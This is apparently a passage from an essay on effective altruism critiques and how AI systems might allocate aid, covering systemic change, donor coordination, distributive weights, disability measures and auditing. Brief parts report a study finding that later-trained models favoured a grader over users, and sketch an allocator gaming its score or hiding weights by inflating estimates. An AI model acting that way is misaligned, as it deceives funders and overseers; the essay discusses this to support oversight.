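AI systems may make this problem worse. A language model learns from what people have written, and they have written far more about malaria deaths than about whether women regain their place in a village after fistula surgery. A model can make a reasonable guess about an effect nobody recorded, but there is little evidence to correct the guess.

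Developers also train models by rewarding answers that score well, which is easiest when a program can check the answer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Multiplying out the inputs for a malaria program is verifiable, while judging the value of a woman's control over her own fertility is open-ended. A system could do the arithmetic very well and make the value judgment badly, and a donor impressed by the arithmetic might trust both.

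Training can also affect whose standards a model follows. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. The versions came from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Those from later in the run sided more with the grader.

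The experiment was not about aid, but it suggests how an AI allocator could go wrong. Suppose a developer trains a system to rate charities and scores each answer by how close it comes to GiveWell's published figure. An answer that adds 0.35 units for the autonomy that contraception gives women will score worse than one that adds nothing. The system will learn to add nothing, even for a funder who has said that autonomy matters. It may still write thoughtfully about autonomy when asked, so its writing is poor evidence of whether autonomy affects its ratings. A better test is to tell the system that a program does more for autonomy and see whether its allocation changes.

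Although developers can't check the true value of autonomy, they can score a system on whether it lists the effects missing from an estimate, identifies which would raise the estimate and which would lower it, and correctly calculates how large each would have to be to change the decision. They can also use programs where researchers measured deaths or income first and stigma or depression later, and reward systems that predict the later results from the earlier ones.

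An AI system that spends money should also store "unknown" and "zero" as different values. For example, if its mandate gives no value for autonomy, the system should ask the funder whether a year of contraception is worth another 0.35 units before rejecting the $50 contraception program.

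## Funding institutional change

Systemic change means changing laws, institutions or economic arrangements, as opposed to delivering goods and services such as bednets. Many critics say that effective altruists do too little to bring it about. They make four different claims:

- Effective altruists could support political change but happen to neglect it.
- Their method can't recognize good political options.
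- Donors who each consider only their own gift miss what they could achieve together.
- Aid weakens the governments that should be serving the poor.

### Neglect of politics

In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2015 review of a book by MacAskill, the philosopher Srinivasan complained that he ignored the deep sources of poverty, such as debt, war, corruption and the rules of international trade. She concluded that effective altruism "leaves everything just as it is". Crary thinks this is partly why the movement attracts so much money.

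But Srinivasan also conceded that effective altruists' principles don't rule out political change. If an anti-capitalist revolution would do the most good, they should support it. Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, built his defense on this point. He argued that no version of the critique is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments. He also allowed that effective altruists might have most reason to spend their money on reform. If so, by neglecting politics they would be failing to follow their own rule.

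The charge of neglect is weaker now than it was in 2015, at least against the largest funder. Coefficient Giving has funds for reducing lead exposure and promoting economic growth, and is expanding its work on aid policy. In December 2025 it named these among the more cost-effective opportunities it had found since 2019. Partly because of them, it lowered its funding bar only slightly that year, although its main funder's assets had grown by about half since 2023.

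GiveWell mostly funds the delivery of services, but some of its grants work through governments. On its recommendation, Coefficient Giving gave $7.8 million to the nonprofit Evidence Action to help two more Indian states run the government's iron supplement program for children. GiveWell expects the grant to raise coverage by about 7 percentage points among tens of millions of children and to prevent more than 500,000 cases of anemia a year. Even if the effect lasted only one year, the grant would cost less than $16 per case prevented. Helping a government run an existing program better is a modest kind of systemic change, and surely not the kind Srinivasan had in mind.

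These figures are forecasts, and Coefficient Giving also bases its optimism about lead and aid policy on estimated cost-effectiveness, not measured results. Funding for policy work has therefore grown faster than the evidence of what it achieves. Coefficient Giving's staff must judge how likely a policy grant is to succeed and how long its effects will last. In 2022 they rated a sample of their own grants only 1.27 times as high as GiveWell's staff did, compared with the threefold gap in the 2025 sample. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that GiveWell's work gets clearer feedback than some of its own.

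### Can the method recognize political options?

Srinivasan describes how MacAskill helped an Oxford student decide whether to enter politics. MacAskill put the odds of a student like her becoming a member of Parliament at one in thirty and the expected value of trying at £8 million, which was enough to justify the attempt. Srinivasan doubts that an aspiring revolutionary would get the same approval, because someone would have to estimate the value and probability of "an unrecognisably different world".

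Zuolo argues that people who always compare options will nearly always find something more urgent and specific to fund than a long political struggle. He notes that effective altruists do take on highly speculative problems, such as asteroids that might hit the Earth. He calls their perspective "cross-eyed" because they look at what is very near or very far away and miss the social problems in between.

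Chappell thinks effective altruists' work on remote risks is evidence against the objection. If they can roughly estimate the value of humanity's whole future, they can also roughly estimate the harm done by racism. Someone who believes that civil rights activism greatly improved society can cite that history as evidence for similar activism today.

He then poses a dilemma for anyone who says that effective altruists can't recognize the need for systemic change:

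1. Either the critics' total evidence supports the view that working for systemic change is a better bet than safer alternatives, or it doesn't.
2. If it does, effective altruist principles recommend working for systemic change.
3. If it doesn't, the critics have no basis for thinking it the better option.
4. So in neither case do they have a coherent objection to the principles.

This is a good reply to Srinivasan. A revolutionary doesn't need a precise forecast but does need some reason to expect the revolution to do more good than harm. Berkey raises a related difficulty for critics who might say that a small chance of a huge benefit justifies working for reform instead of giving bednets. The same reasoning could justify working to prevent human extinction, which many of these critics consider misguided.

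Zuolo's examples of Gandhi, King and Mandela are harder to dismiss, since their movements would have looked like poor bets at the start. But he chose them knowing they had succeeded. A donor at the time would have seen many movements with similar hopes, most of them now forgotten. We would need to know how many failed and what the successes were worth to decide whether a donor using the method would have been wrong to reject them all.

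### What funders could do together

Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, offers a different objection. In the paper's example, two donors can each lift one person out of poverty by giving to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. If both give instead to a group lobbying against immigration restrictions, the restrictions will fall and millions will escape poverty, but if only one does, that gift will achieve nothing. When both choose GiveDirectly, each does the most good possible given the other's choice, yet together they do far less than they could.

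The same thing can happen with more funders. Suppose ten funders hold $1 million each, and direct aid produces 20,000 units of value per $1 million. A reform would produce 1,000,000 units, but it needs the full $10 million and anything less achieves nothing. (The figures are invented.)

| Funders backing the reform | Units from the reform | Units from direct aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
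| 1 | 0 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| 9 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

If a funder expects the others to choose direct aid, its own million would achieve nothing if spent on the reform but would produce 20,000 units if spent on aid. If all ten reason this way, they produce 200,000 units in total, when they could have produced a million units by funding the reform together.

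Dietz thinks effective altruists have obligations as a group, but he doesn't conclude that individuals should stop trying to do the most good they can. To meet these group obligations, they could use team reasoning, in which each person works out the best plan for the group and then does their part. Berkey (2019) replied in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* that this is not a plausible interpretation of what the institutional critics meant. He may be right, but the ten funders would still lose 800,000 units.

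Defenders of individual reasoning respond that people have to decide in light of what others will actually do. McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, writes that "I am neither a community nor a state". He compares the critics to someone who condemns a doctor for treating war victims instead of working to end the war's causes. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, imagines hundreds of children drowning in a lake while the townspeople build a fence around it. He argues that a volunteer whose help would make no difference to the fence should rescue children instead.

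Freiman's verdict on the lake is right, but only because he stipulates that the volunteer makes no difference. A funder, however, might bring the reform's budget to $10 million, in which case its gift is worth 1,000,000 units. It should therefore back the reform if there is more than a 2 percent chance that the other nine funders will. If those nine decide independently, each must be about 65 percent likely to join for the chance to reach 2 percent.

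Even then, the group does badly if its members simply hope that everyone will back the reform. If each of the ten funders has a 65 percent chance of backing it, at least one will almost always drop out, and the others' money will be wasted. On average, the group will produce about 83,000 units, less than half of what direct aid alone would have produced.

The ten funders need a way to commit together, and Freiman suggests a dominant assurance contract. For example, a donor pledges $5,000 to an immigration campaign, and the organizer collects the money only if pledges reach $10 million. If they don't, the donor keeps the $5,000 and gets a $200 bonus. Under such a contract, each of the ten funders should pledge even if it expects the others not to, because if the plan fails, the funder can still spend its million on direct aid and also receives the bonus. The organizer takes on the risk. At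 the same bonus rate of 4 percent, it would owe $360,000 if nine funders pledged and the tenth refused.

Freiman concludes that effective altruists who can arrange such contracts don't need team reasoning. Broi reaches a similar conclusion in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*. He argues that in real life donors can talk to one another, and an individual can propose a joint plan because doing so is likely to do a lot of good. That seems right, but somebody first has to notice that a joint plan is worth proposing.

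### Increasing returns and Chappell's dilemma

Broi thinks effective altruists may overlook options with increasing returns, where money achieves little until there is enough of it, because they usually assume diminishing returns. That assumption leads them to favor neglected problems and to fund the best available opportunity first, then the next best. This approach works well for bednets but badly for options with increasing returns.

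An analyst who rates the reform by what the next $1 million would do scores it zero and drops it from the list, so nobody calculates what $10 million would do. A single funder with an income of $1 million a year could make the same mistake, even with no other funders to coordinate with. If it spends each year's money on direct aid, it produces 200,000 units in a decade. If it saves the money instead, it can pay for the reform, but the people it would have helped in the meantime go without.

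This reveals a gap in Chappell's dilemma. The ten funders' evidence favors the reform if they act together, but not if any one of them acts alone. If Chappell means the options open to one funder at a time, then he is wrong that people whose evidence doesn't favor the reform have no basis for supporting it, because the ten have a strong basis as a group. If he means to include joint plans, the dilemma holds, and effective altruist principles recommend the reform. But an allocator who compares charities only by the value of the next dollar will never discover this. Chappell has therefore defended the goal of doing the most good, but not the usual method of working out how to do it.

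Chappell replies to Broi in a footnote that they have a factual disagreement about particular causes, not a case of bias. He expects that large funders would pay for systemic change if someone showed them compelling evidence that a large grant would do disproportionate good. This is plausible for a funder as big as Coefficient Giving, which can afford the whole $10 million and so would be considering a single grant that does five times as much good per dollar as direct aid. It is less plausible for small donors, and even a large funder is unlikely to receive compelling evidence about an option its analysts have already screened out.

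Broi admits that uncontroversial examples of increasing returns are hard to find. A law either passes or fails, but nobody knows in advance how much money it will take, and this uncertainty can remove the problem. Suppose the reform is equally likely to need any amount up to $20 million. Each $1 million then raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, which is worth 50,000 units, so a single funder should back the reform even if nobody else does. If the reform instead needs between $5 million and $15 million, a single funder giving $1 million alone would achieve nothing. In both cases, ten funders together would have a 50 percent chance of success, worth 500,000 units.

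Whether donors need to coordinate depends on whether early money raises the chance of success at all. In a heavily funded election campaign it probably does. Broi points out that one more donor to Hillary Clinton in 2016 would have changed her odds slightly, and many more would have changed them roughly in proportion, or less. (Dietz notes that she lost despite outspending Donald Trump by about $370 million.) A cause with no organization and no allies in government may be more like a case where the first $5 million is wasted. An allocator can check by asking what a campaign would do with $1 million, $5 million and $20 million, and rating each budget separately.

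### Aid and governments

McMahan dismisses most philosophers who criticize effective altruism, but he takes one objection from development researchers seriously. Citing the economist Angus Deaton and Emily Clough, he says there is strong evidence that aid can hold back progress in the long run. Charities can undermine state services that might have done more good. Relief can reduce popular discontent enough to keep a dictator in power. A government that leaves health care to foreign donors can spend its own money on soldiers and weapons.

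Broi, drawing on the philosopher Joshua Kissel, describes another way this could happen. When a charity opens a better clinic or school, the poor people most likely to demand improvements from the state may switch to the charity and direct their demands there. The state service then loses its most effective critics, and lasting reform becomes harder to win.

The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks each donor has most reason to support the charity with the best demonstrated results, but that this conflicts with what all donors together have most reason to do, which is to reduce poverty in the long term. In *Being Good in a World of Uncertainty*, a reply to Temkin, Lechterman blames this conflict on the way effective altruists measure results. By his analogy, a diet of sugar looks excellent if it is judged only by energy and satisfaction over the next hour. He would also judge charities, including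 those that give cash transfers, by their effects on a country's institutions, since people who can rely on money from abroad have less reason to make demands on their government.

In the earlier example, $1 million of direct aid produces 20,000 units and the reform is worth 1,000,000, so the aid would do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of the reform by more than 2 percentage points. An effect that large would be surprising from one grant, but less so from decades of aid that paid for most of a country's clinics. An analyst who assesses each grant separately could approve all of them without considering their combined effect. GiveWell's deduction for displaced funding accounts for money that other funders would have spent, but not for pressure that citizens would have put on their government.

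The objection also applies to some programs much more than others, because it assumes that the government would provide the service if enough people demanded it. Where a government can't or won't, withholding malaria medicine leads to children's deaths and achieves nothing politically. The Indian iron program may even help, because it improves a service that citizens can hold their government responsible for. Lechterman suggests handing aid projects over to local control after a set period, or paying for community organizing so that poor people can press their own demands.

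Berkey adds that global reforms take so long that they would mostly benefit people other than those aid could help now. He leaves open whether helping those future people could ever justify giving less aid today, but he denies that respect for today's poor could require such a cut.

### An adviser with millions of users

A small donor can usually treat everyone else's giving as fixed, but an AI system that advises millions of people influences much of that giving. Suppose 10,000 users with $1,000 each ask the same system where to donate. Every conversation runs on a copy of the same model, so the answers will tend to be the same. If each answer is based only on that user's $1,000, which does nothing for the $10 million reform by itself, the system will recommend direct aid. Together the users will then produce 200,000 units instead of the million they could have produced by funding the reform.

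According to evidential decision theory, a person's choice can be a sign of what someone else will choose if both deliberate in the same way. Broi mentions this reasoning when discussing a human case, but it fits AI models better. Two donors who share a philosophy may still think quite differently, whereas two copies of a model differ mainly in what their users have told them. Each copy's recommendation is therefore more like a policy than a single piece of advice, so the system should work out what would happen if it gave the same answer to everyone who asked a similar question.

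A small charity that can use another $500,000 well may be the best choice for any one of an AI system's 10,000 users, but if they all follow the same advice, it will get $10 million. The system should track how much more money each charity can use and recommend the next one when the first has enough. It should also be more careful about errors than a human adviser needs to be, because an error in a widely used model can misdirect thousands of gifts to the same charity. When donors rely on different sources, they make different mistakes, some of which cancel out.

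Identical copies don't guarantee coordination, because the users make the final decision. If the system recommends the reform and 70 percent of users agree, the campaign gets $7 million and fails, and the users lose the 140,000 units their money would have produced as direct aid. A contract like Freiman's would prevent this by collecting the pledges only if they reached $10 million. The copies can't normally see each other's conversations, so the developer would have to keep a shared record of the pledges, and users should be able to inspect it.

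A system that turns 10,000 small gifts into a $10 million campaign is exercising political power. Crary objects that effective altruists, like some other very large philanthropies, shape policy with little accountability. Her objection would apply even more strongly to a technology company whose product steered other people's money towards changing a law, perhaps in a country where neither the company nor the donors are based. A high estimate of the benefits doesn't answer this objection, because the people who would live under the law didn't choose the values behind the estimate, and many may reject those values.

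People may also dispute the factual case for a reform. Srinivasan associates global capitalism with the poverty that effective altruists try to relieve. Freiman thinks capitalism has greatly reduced human suffering, and that Social Security and price controls on drugs harm future generations by slowing growth and innovation. Either could put their own beliefs into an expected value calculation and get a strong case for a reform the other would oppose. A donor who backs the wrong side does limited damage, but an AI system with millions of users could help that side win.

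Refusing to discuss politics doesn't make the system neutral, because sending everyone to direct aid leaves reforms without money and, if Deaton is right, may also weaken some governments. A better default is to describe political options alongside the others, with their main assumptions and the best case against them. The system should tell users when it is making the same recommendation to many people, and when its developer has a financial interest in the law in question. It should add a user's pledge to a campaign only if the user has explicitly chosen to take part. If it spends money under a mandate, it should fund political work only when the mandate explicitly allows it.

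## Equality, priority to the worst off, and rights

An allocator that considers only how much benefit its budget produces will pass over people who are expensive to reach. In the running example, program A averts a death from malaria for $5,000. If averting a death costs $8,000 in a remote district with bad roads and scattered villages, the allocator will fund program A first.

| District | Deaths averted with $1 million | Units of value |
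|---|---|---|
| Accessible | 200 | 25,400 |
| Remote | 125 | 15,875 |

Under the strong rule, the whole million goes to the accessible district. The two districts tie only if a benefit in the remote one counts 1.6 times as much (25,400 ÷ 15,875 = 1.6). An allocator that chose the remote district would let 75 more children die, so it would need a strong reason. But many people would find it unfair to leave the remote children without medicine year after year because they live far from a road.

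### Three views about distribution

Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever anyone else has. Sufficientarians care most that everyone has enough. Simple versions of these views can be written as formulas, where *w* is a person's wellbeing:

- Sum: add up everyone's *w*.
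- Equality: add up everyone's *w*, then subtract *k* times the gap between each pair of people.
- Priority: add up everyone's *f*(*w*), where *f* rises more slowly as *w* gets higher. The square root is one example.
- Sufficiency: add up everyone's *w*, but count nothing above *s*, the level that is enough.

Pummer and MacAskill imagine two people, Anya with 1 unit of wellbeing and Basilio with 10. The table scores four outcomes for them.

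| Anya, Basilio | Sum | Equality (*k* = 0.5) | Priority (√*w*) | Sufficiency (*s* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10 | 11 | 6.5 | 4.16 | 6 |
| 2, 10 | 12 | 8 | 4.58 | 7 |
| 1, 11 | 12 | 7 | 4.32 | 6 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The sum is the only measure on which it doesn't matter who gets an extra unit. With the square root, the unit does 2.7 times as much good if it goes to Anya. Pummer and MacAskill point out that preferring Anya is still impartial, because anyone else with 1 unit would get the same preference.

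The sufficiency formula depends heavily on *s*. If *s* were 12, Anya and Basilio would both be below it, and the formula would no longer favor Anya. An allocator that only counted how many people it lifted above the line would do even worse, because people just below the line cost the least to lift.

### What diminishing returns already do

GiveWell values doublings of consumption, so it counts an extra $100 as worth nearly twice as much to someone living on $300 a year as to someone living on $600. An allocator that handed out cash to maximize value on this measure would already favor the poorest people it could reach, even if it treated everyone's life as mattering equally, because money improves the lives of poorer people more.

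A priority weight also makes the same improvement count for more when it goes to a poorer person. If the weight is inversely proportional to income, an extra dollar for the person on $300 counts four times as much as a dollar for the person on $600. Diminishing returns double its value, and the priority weight doubles it again. An allocator should check that priority has not already been counted. If GiveWell's donors valued doublings of income partly out of concern for the worst off, an extra weight would count that concern twice.

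The priority view supports a weight above 1 for the remote district only if the allocator judges people's prospects before anyone falls ill. A newborn with no clinic nearby has worse prospects than one who lives near a road. If the allocator judges whole lives instead, the children who would die in the remote district are no worse off than those who would die in the other, because a child who dies of malaria at age one has had a very short life in either place. Survival isn't a larger benefit for the remote children either, since they will probably have poorer lives. Prioritarians disagree about whether to judge prospects or whole lives.

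### Levelling down

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the levelling-down objection to equality. If half of a population is blind, blinding the other half would remove the inequality. Someone who thinks equality is good in itself seems committed to saying that blinding them would be better in one way, even though it would help nobody.

Larry Temkin accepts this conclusion but denies that it is absurd, because an outcome can be better in one way and far worse overall. The formula can give the same result, since with two people it counts reducing Basilio to Anya's level as an improvement only if *k* is above 1. Other egalitarians say that equality has value only when somebody gains from it, or that inequality is bad only when it results from injustice. The priority view avoids the objection, since taking wellbeing from Basilio never raises the total.

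Aid allocators can level down by withholding help from people who are better off. If a developer tells an AI system to narrow the gap in death rates between two districts, the system could do so by withdrawing medicine from the healthier one. The developer should instead tell it to lower the higher death rate.

### Gabriel's critique

In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, the philosopher Gabriel distinguishes two versions of effective altruism. The thin version holds only that we should do the most good we can. The thick version, which he thinks explains many of the movement's judgments, holds that the good is mostly wellbeing, that we should aim for the largest total, and that cost-effectiveness analysis and trials show how to reach it. He grants that the thick version often favors poor people, because money does more for them, but he objects that it gives no independent weight to equality,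 to the urgent claims of the worst off, or to rights.

Gabriel's example about equality has two villages in different countries, both in need and unaware of each other. A donor can split the money equally, or give it all to one village and do slightly more good in total. Neither village could come to resent or dominate the other, so followers of the thick version have no reason to split the money. Gabriel thinks many people would find it unfair to give one village everything and the other nothing when the difference in total benefit is so small.

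One participant in the online discussion *Iason Gabriel writes what's wrong with effective altruism* expected the village that was easier to help to be the poorer one, in which case egalitarians should want it to get more. But this changes the case instead of answering the objection. A better answer is that no real estimate is accurate enough to detect a slight difference, so a donor can split the money between the villages without giving up any benefit they could be confident of.

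Gabriel's case about the poorest is harder. A donor can fund a program for literate men in cities, which lifts many of them out of poverty, or one for illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, which has some success but raises total welfare less. He says microfinance studies have found donors facing this choice. The very poorest are often ill, isolated and without marketable skills, so programs that work for them must provide several kinds of help at once, which costs more. If donors always choose the men, the poorest never get help.

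Suppose the same money could double a year's consumption for either 100 men living on $600 or 60 widows living on $300. If each doubling counts as one unit, helping the men produces 100 units and helping the widows 60. With the priority weight used above, each widow's gain counts twice as much as each man's, so the widows' total rises to 120 and they would get the money. But if the money could help only 49 widows, their weighted total would be 98, and the men would get it. A participant in the same online discussion made the general point that however much extra weight the poorest get, someone can construct a case in which they lose. Only absolute priority for the poorest would rule that out, but this is hard to accept because it would mean choosing a tiny benefit for one widow over large benefits for any number of slightly less poor people.

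Gabriel suggests that priority to the worst off may be a basic part of morality, or that it may follow from the need to justify state coercion to those who do worst under it. The second reason would apply more to governments than to foreign donors, who don't coerce anyone.

Gabriel also imagines a choice between two national plans for HIV. One spends everything on condoms, which he assumes prevent far more harm per dollar than antiretroviral drugs. The other shifts 10 percent of the money to the drugs, so that people who already have the virus get some treatment. If the drugs saved a tenth as many lives per dollar, the second plan would save 91 lives for every 100 saved by the first. (Treatment also prevents transmission, so the real difference is smaller.) Gabriel argues that people may reasonably prefer to live in a society where the sick can hope for treatment. An allocator could count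 this hope as a benefit, but it would have to be worth about nine lives for every 100 to make the two plans equal.

Gabriel expects some effective altruists to insist that only the total matters, or that fairness is a concern for states and not for private donors. He thinks both replies ignore the chance that they are wrong about morality, and that they would drive away people who care about fairness. Instead, he proposes that the movement should:

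- use equality and priority to break ties;
- audit its recommended programs for serious harms to individuals or groups;
- offer rankings with distribution weights to donors who want them;
- look for programs that do well under several moral views.

In *Effective altruism: an elucidation and a defence*, Halstead, Schubert, Millum and colleagues reply that Gabriel describes effective altruism too narrowly. They think it reasonable to believe that the Against Malaria Foundation does very well by the standards of equality, priority and sufficiency. A reader objected that the claim was weak, since nobody had ranked charities by the values of people who care most about equality. The paper's defenders answered that they had claimed only what their evidence supported. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019) also defines the movement to include people who hold any of the three views.

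These replies show that an egalitarian can be an effective altruist, but one who uses GiveWell's rankings still relies on totals. The claim about malaria nets is plausible, because they mostly save young children in poor countries who would otherwise have had very short lives. But the claim doesn't help an allocator choose between the accessible district and the remote one. Gabriel's proposal for optional weights would help, and it would take little extra work, since the allocator would need the same estimates anyway.

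### Disability

Like DALYs, the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) that health economists often use can make saving a disabled person count for less, because they weight each year of life by a rating of its quality. Suppose two people would each live another 10 years if saved, and one has a disability that lowers the rating from 1 to 0.6. Saving that person counts as 6 QALYs, and saving the other counts as 10. An allocator that maximized QALYs would therefore save six people without the disability rather than nine people with it. The National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, objects to QALYs for this reason.

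Raising the rating to 1 would solve this problem but create another, because preventing or curing the disability would then count for nothing. Researchers have proposed measures that value added years separately from improvements in quality of life. One measure, the equal value of life years gained, counts every added year the same, whether or not the person is disabled, but counts improvements in quality only in years the person would have lived anyway. Another, health years in total, also counts added years equally but includes improvements in quality during those years as well.

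| Effect of treatment | QALYs | Equal value of life years gained | Health years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a nondisabled person 10 more years | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gives a disabled person 10 more years | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Gives a disabled person 10 more years and cures the disability | 10 | 10 | 14 |

Each measure in the table has a problem. QALYs undervalue the disabled person's survival. The equal-value measure assigns no value to the cure in the last row. Health years in total scores the last treatment 14 and the first 10, although both turn an immediate death into 10 healthy years. Any measure that adds the value of saving someone to the value of curing them will have at least one of these problems.

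The National Council on Disability describes several other methods, including GRACE, which applies diminishing returns to health. Under GRACE, the same improvement counts for more when a person is in worse health, much as a dollar counts for more when a person is poorer.

Advocates disagree about whether the equal-value measure goes far enough. *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021), by lawyers at the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, argues that using QALYs is illegal even alongside the equal-value measure. Families USA (2024), a consumer health group, urged the US government to state explicitly that it allows the measure, so that analysts can still work out fair prices for drugs.

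For an allocator that mainly saves lives, the equal-value measure seems the best of the three. It never ranks people's survival by disability, and its limitation matters only when one treatment both extends life and improves it. GiveWell already does something similar, since its weights for averting a death depend on age, not disability. An AI system with access to medical records could easily reintroduce ranking by disability by calculating healthy years for each recipient.

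### The law in the United States

US law restricts these measures but doesn't ban them. The Affordable Care Act forbids Medicare to use a cost-per-QALY threshold when deciding what to cover or pay for (quoted by the asthma and allergy charity AAFA, 2023). When Medicare negotiates drug prices, the Inflation Reduction Act forbids it to use evidence in a way that values extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person less than extending someone else's. GiveWell's weights would break this rule because they value preventing an old person's death less than preventing a child's.

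*Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), a rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), extended the protection for disabled people. Organizations that take HHS money, such as hospitals and state agencies, may not deny or limit services by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. For example, an insurer covered by the rule can't value extending the lives of people with cystic fibrosis less when it decides which drugs to offer. HHS says the rule prohibits the discriminatory use of a method, not any particular method. *Value assessment methods* (2024), the section in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers any "measure, assessment, or tool", including one used through a contract or license, so a hospital can't avoid the rule by buying an AI system that does the discounting.

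That provision still stands, but on September 23 a federal court in Texas vacated the rule's requirement to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs, according to LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026). NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) reports that the government had declined to defend its own regulation. In DREDF's *Joint Statement on Resolution* (2026), disability groups condemned the settlement that led to the order but noted that it left the rest of the 2024 rule in place.

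The *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further and prohibit all federal health programs from using prices based on QALYs. As of June 2026, it hadn't moved beyond its referral to committee. None of these laws applies to a private donor that takes no federal health money, so most aid allocators have to settle the matter on moral grounds.

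### Rights as limits and as claims

A right can forbid an allocator from treating someone in a certain way, however much good that would do. Defenders of effective altruism can reply that their definition already excludes violating such constraints. MacAskill adds that nobody is obliged to maximize the good by violating someone's rights. GiveWell's refusal to fund coercive family planning is an example of this kind of limit, which an allocator can apply before it calculates anything.

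Gabriel's main case about rights doesn't fit that answer. In it, dangerous factories have lifted many people in a country out of poverty, but accidents kill and maim workers. Campaigners ask a donor to support safety laws that would protect workers but reduce the number of jobs. Gabriel expects most effective altruists to refuse, even if they had no other use for the money, because they would think poor people better off with the factories than without them. He objects that this accepts severe harm to some people in order to help others.

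But the factory owners have injured the workers, and the government has failed to stop them. A donor who refuses to fund the campaign hasn't injured any workers, so a limit on the donor's own conduct can't require the donor to pay for it. To support the campaign on the basis of rights, the allocator has to treat other people's violations as especially bad outcomes that are worth paying to prevent. It can do that within a cost-effectiveness estimate by giving extra weight to a death that an employer could and should have prevented. It also has to count the people who would lose their jobs and fall back into poverty.

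A right can also be a claim to aid. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries harm the global poor by imposing unfair trade rules and by letting dictators sell their countries' resources and borrow in their names. Gabriel cites estimates that trade protection costs people in the poorest countries about $100 billion a year, and illicit financial flows another $25 billion. If Pogge is right, some of what rich people call charity is compensation, which they owe to the people harmed even if others need the money more.

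The reply that cost-effectiveness applies only within moral limits is weaker here, because the objection is that part of the budget already belongs to someone. MacAskill acknowledges that effective altruists are unlikely to work on correcting an injustice if they could do more good elsewhere. A defender can instead dispute the debt, since it is hard to say how well off poor countries would be under fairer rules, or how much any one donor owes. Even if the debt is real, it is owed to hundreds of millions of people, and no donor can repay them all, so it seems reasonable to choose those whom the money would help most. Pogge himself has argued that aid organizations should prevent as much harm as they can per dollar, giving extra weight to the worst off.

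Claims of justice are therefore most important when an allocator can identify both the wrong and its victims. If officials built the accessible district's clinics with money meant for the remote district, the remote children have a claim that the other children lack, and a weight of 1.6 might be justified. The remote children's strongest claim would be against those officials, but if a fund were set up to compensate them, cheaper medicine elsewhere wouldn't justify spending its money there.

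### Building fairness into a procedure

The table shows how many deaths an allocator would avert under different procedures, assuming that costs stay constant within each district.

| Procedure | Accessible | Remote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the highest estimate | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Weight of 2 on the remote district | 0 | 125 | 125 |
| One-fifth of the money guaranteed to the remote district | 160 | 25 | 185 |
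| Coin toss for the whole million (average) | 100 | 62.5 | 162.5 |

Weights work well when an allocator is comparing many programs, but they can have abrupt effects. Here, a weight of 1.5 leaves the allocation unchanged, but raising it to 1.7 moves all the money. Diminishing returns would make the change more gradual.

A guaranteed minimum avoids that jump. It fits the view that everyone is entitled to some basic care, but it saves 15 fewer lives in the example. It doesn't require deciding how much more one child's benefit counts than another's, though somebody still has to choose what share to set aside. Gabriel's plan with 10 percent for HIV treatment works this way.

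A lottery gives each district an equal chance, but it averts 37.5 fewer deaths on average than funding the accessible district. Splitting the money equally would avert 162.5 deaths, the same as the lottery's average, and would leave neither district without help. A lottery makes more sense when the allocator can't divide the aid, as with a single medical team, or when the candidates are equally needy and cost the same to help. In a village with 100 such households and enough cash for 40, a draw prevents favoritism without reducing the expected benefit.

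Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis is a more systematic way to set weights. An analyst estimates how healthy each group is now, how much each program would add to each group's health, and who would lose if the money went elsewhere. The analyst then scores the resulting distributions with a formula that includes a number, *ε*, for how much inequality matters. With one common formula, the weight on a small gain in the remote district is

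(average health in the accessible district ÷ average health in the remote district)^*ε*

Suppose healthy life expectancy is 60 years in the accessible district and 50 in the remote one. If *ε* is 0, the remote district's weight is 1 and only the total counts. The weight rises to 1.2 if *ε* is 1 and to 1.6 if *ε* is about 2.6. The method leaves the choice of *ε* open, but the allocator must use the same value everywhere and so can't invent a special weight for a favorite program. Because the method uses district averages, it can also miss very sick people in the healthier district.

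### What overseers can audit

A guaranteed minimum is the easiest of these procedures to audit, because an overseer only has to compare an AI system's payments with the promised share. The funder should set the list of remote districts in advance. Otherwise, the system could meet its target by counting places that are barely remote.

Overseers can audit weights if the system records each estimate before and after weighting. They can then recalculate the ranking with no weight, or with a different *ε*, and see how much benefit the system gave up for fairness. If the system instead raises its estimate of how many deaths the remote program will avert in order to favor it, overseers can't see the weight. Distributional analysis takes more work to check because overseers also need reliable data on each group's health.

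People can audit a lottery if the system publishes the list of candidates first and takes its random number from an outside source. Asking a language model to pick a household at random doesn't meet that standard.

Rights are harder to audit. Overseers can use payment records and messages to check whether the system lied to a donor or funded a banned organization, but they need interviews to find out whether a charity's staff pressured a woman into using contraception. An instruction simply to "be fair" gives them nothing definite to check, though they can test what fairness judgments a language model makes. Discrimination against disabled people is easier to test for. Overseers can give the system two cases that differ only in the person's disability and compare the values it puts on saving their lives. The values should be the same unless the disability affects how well the treatment works.

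## Recipients' own preferences and cash transfers

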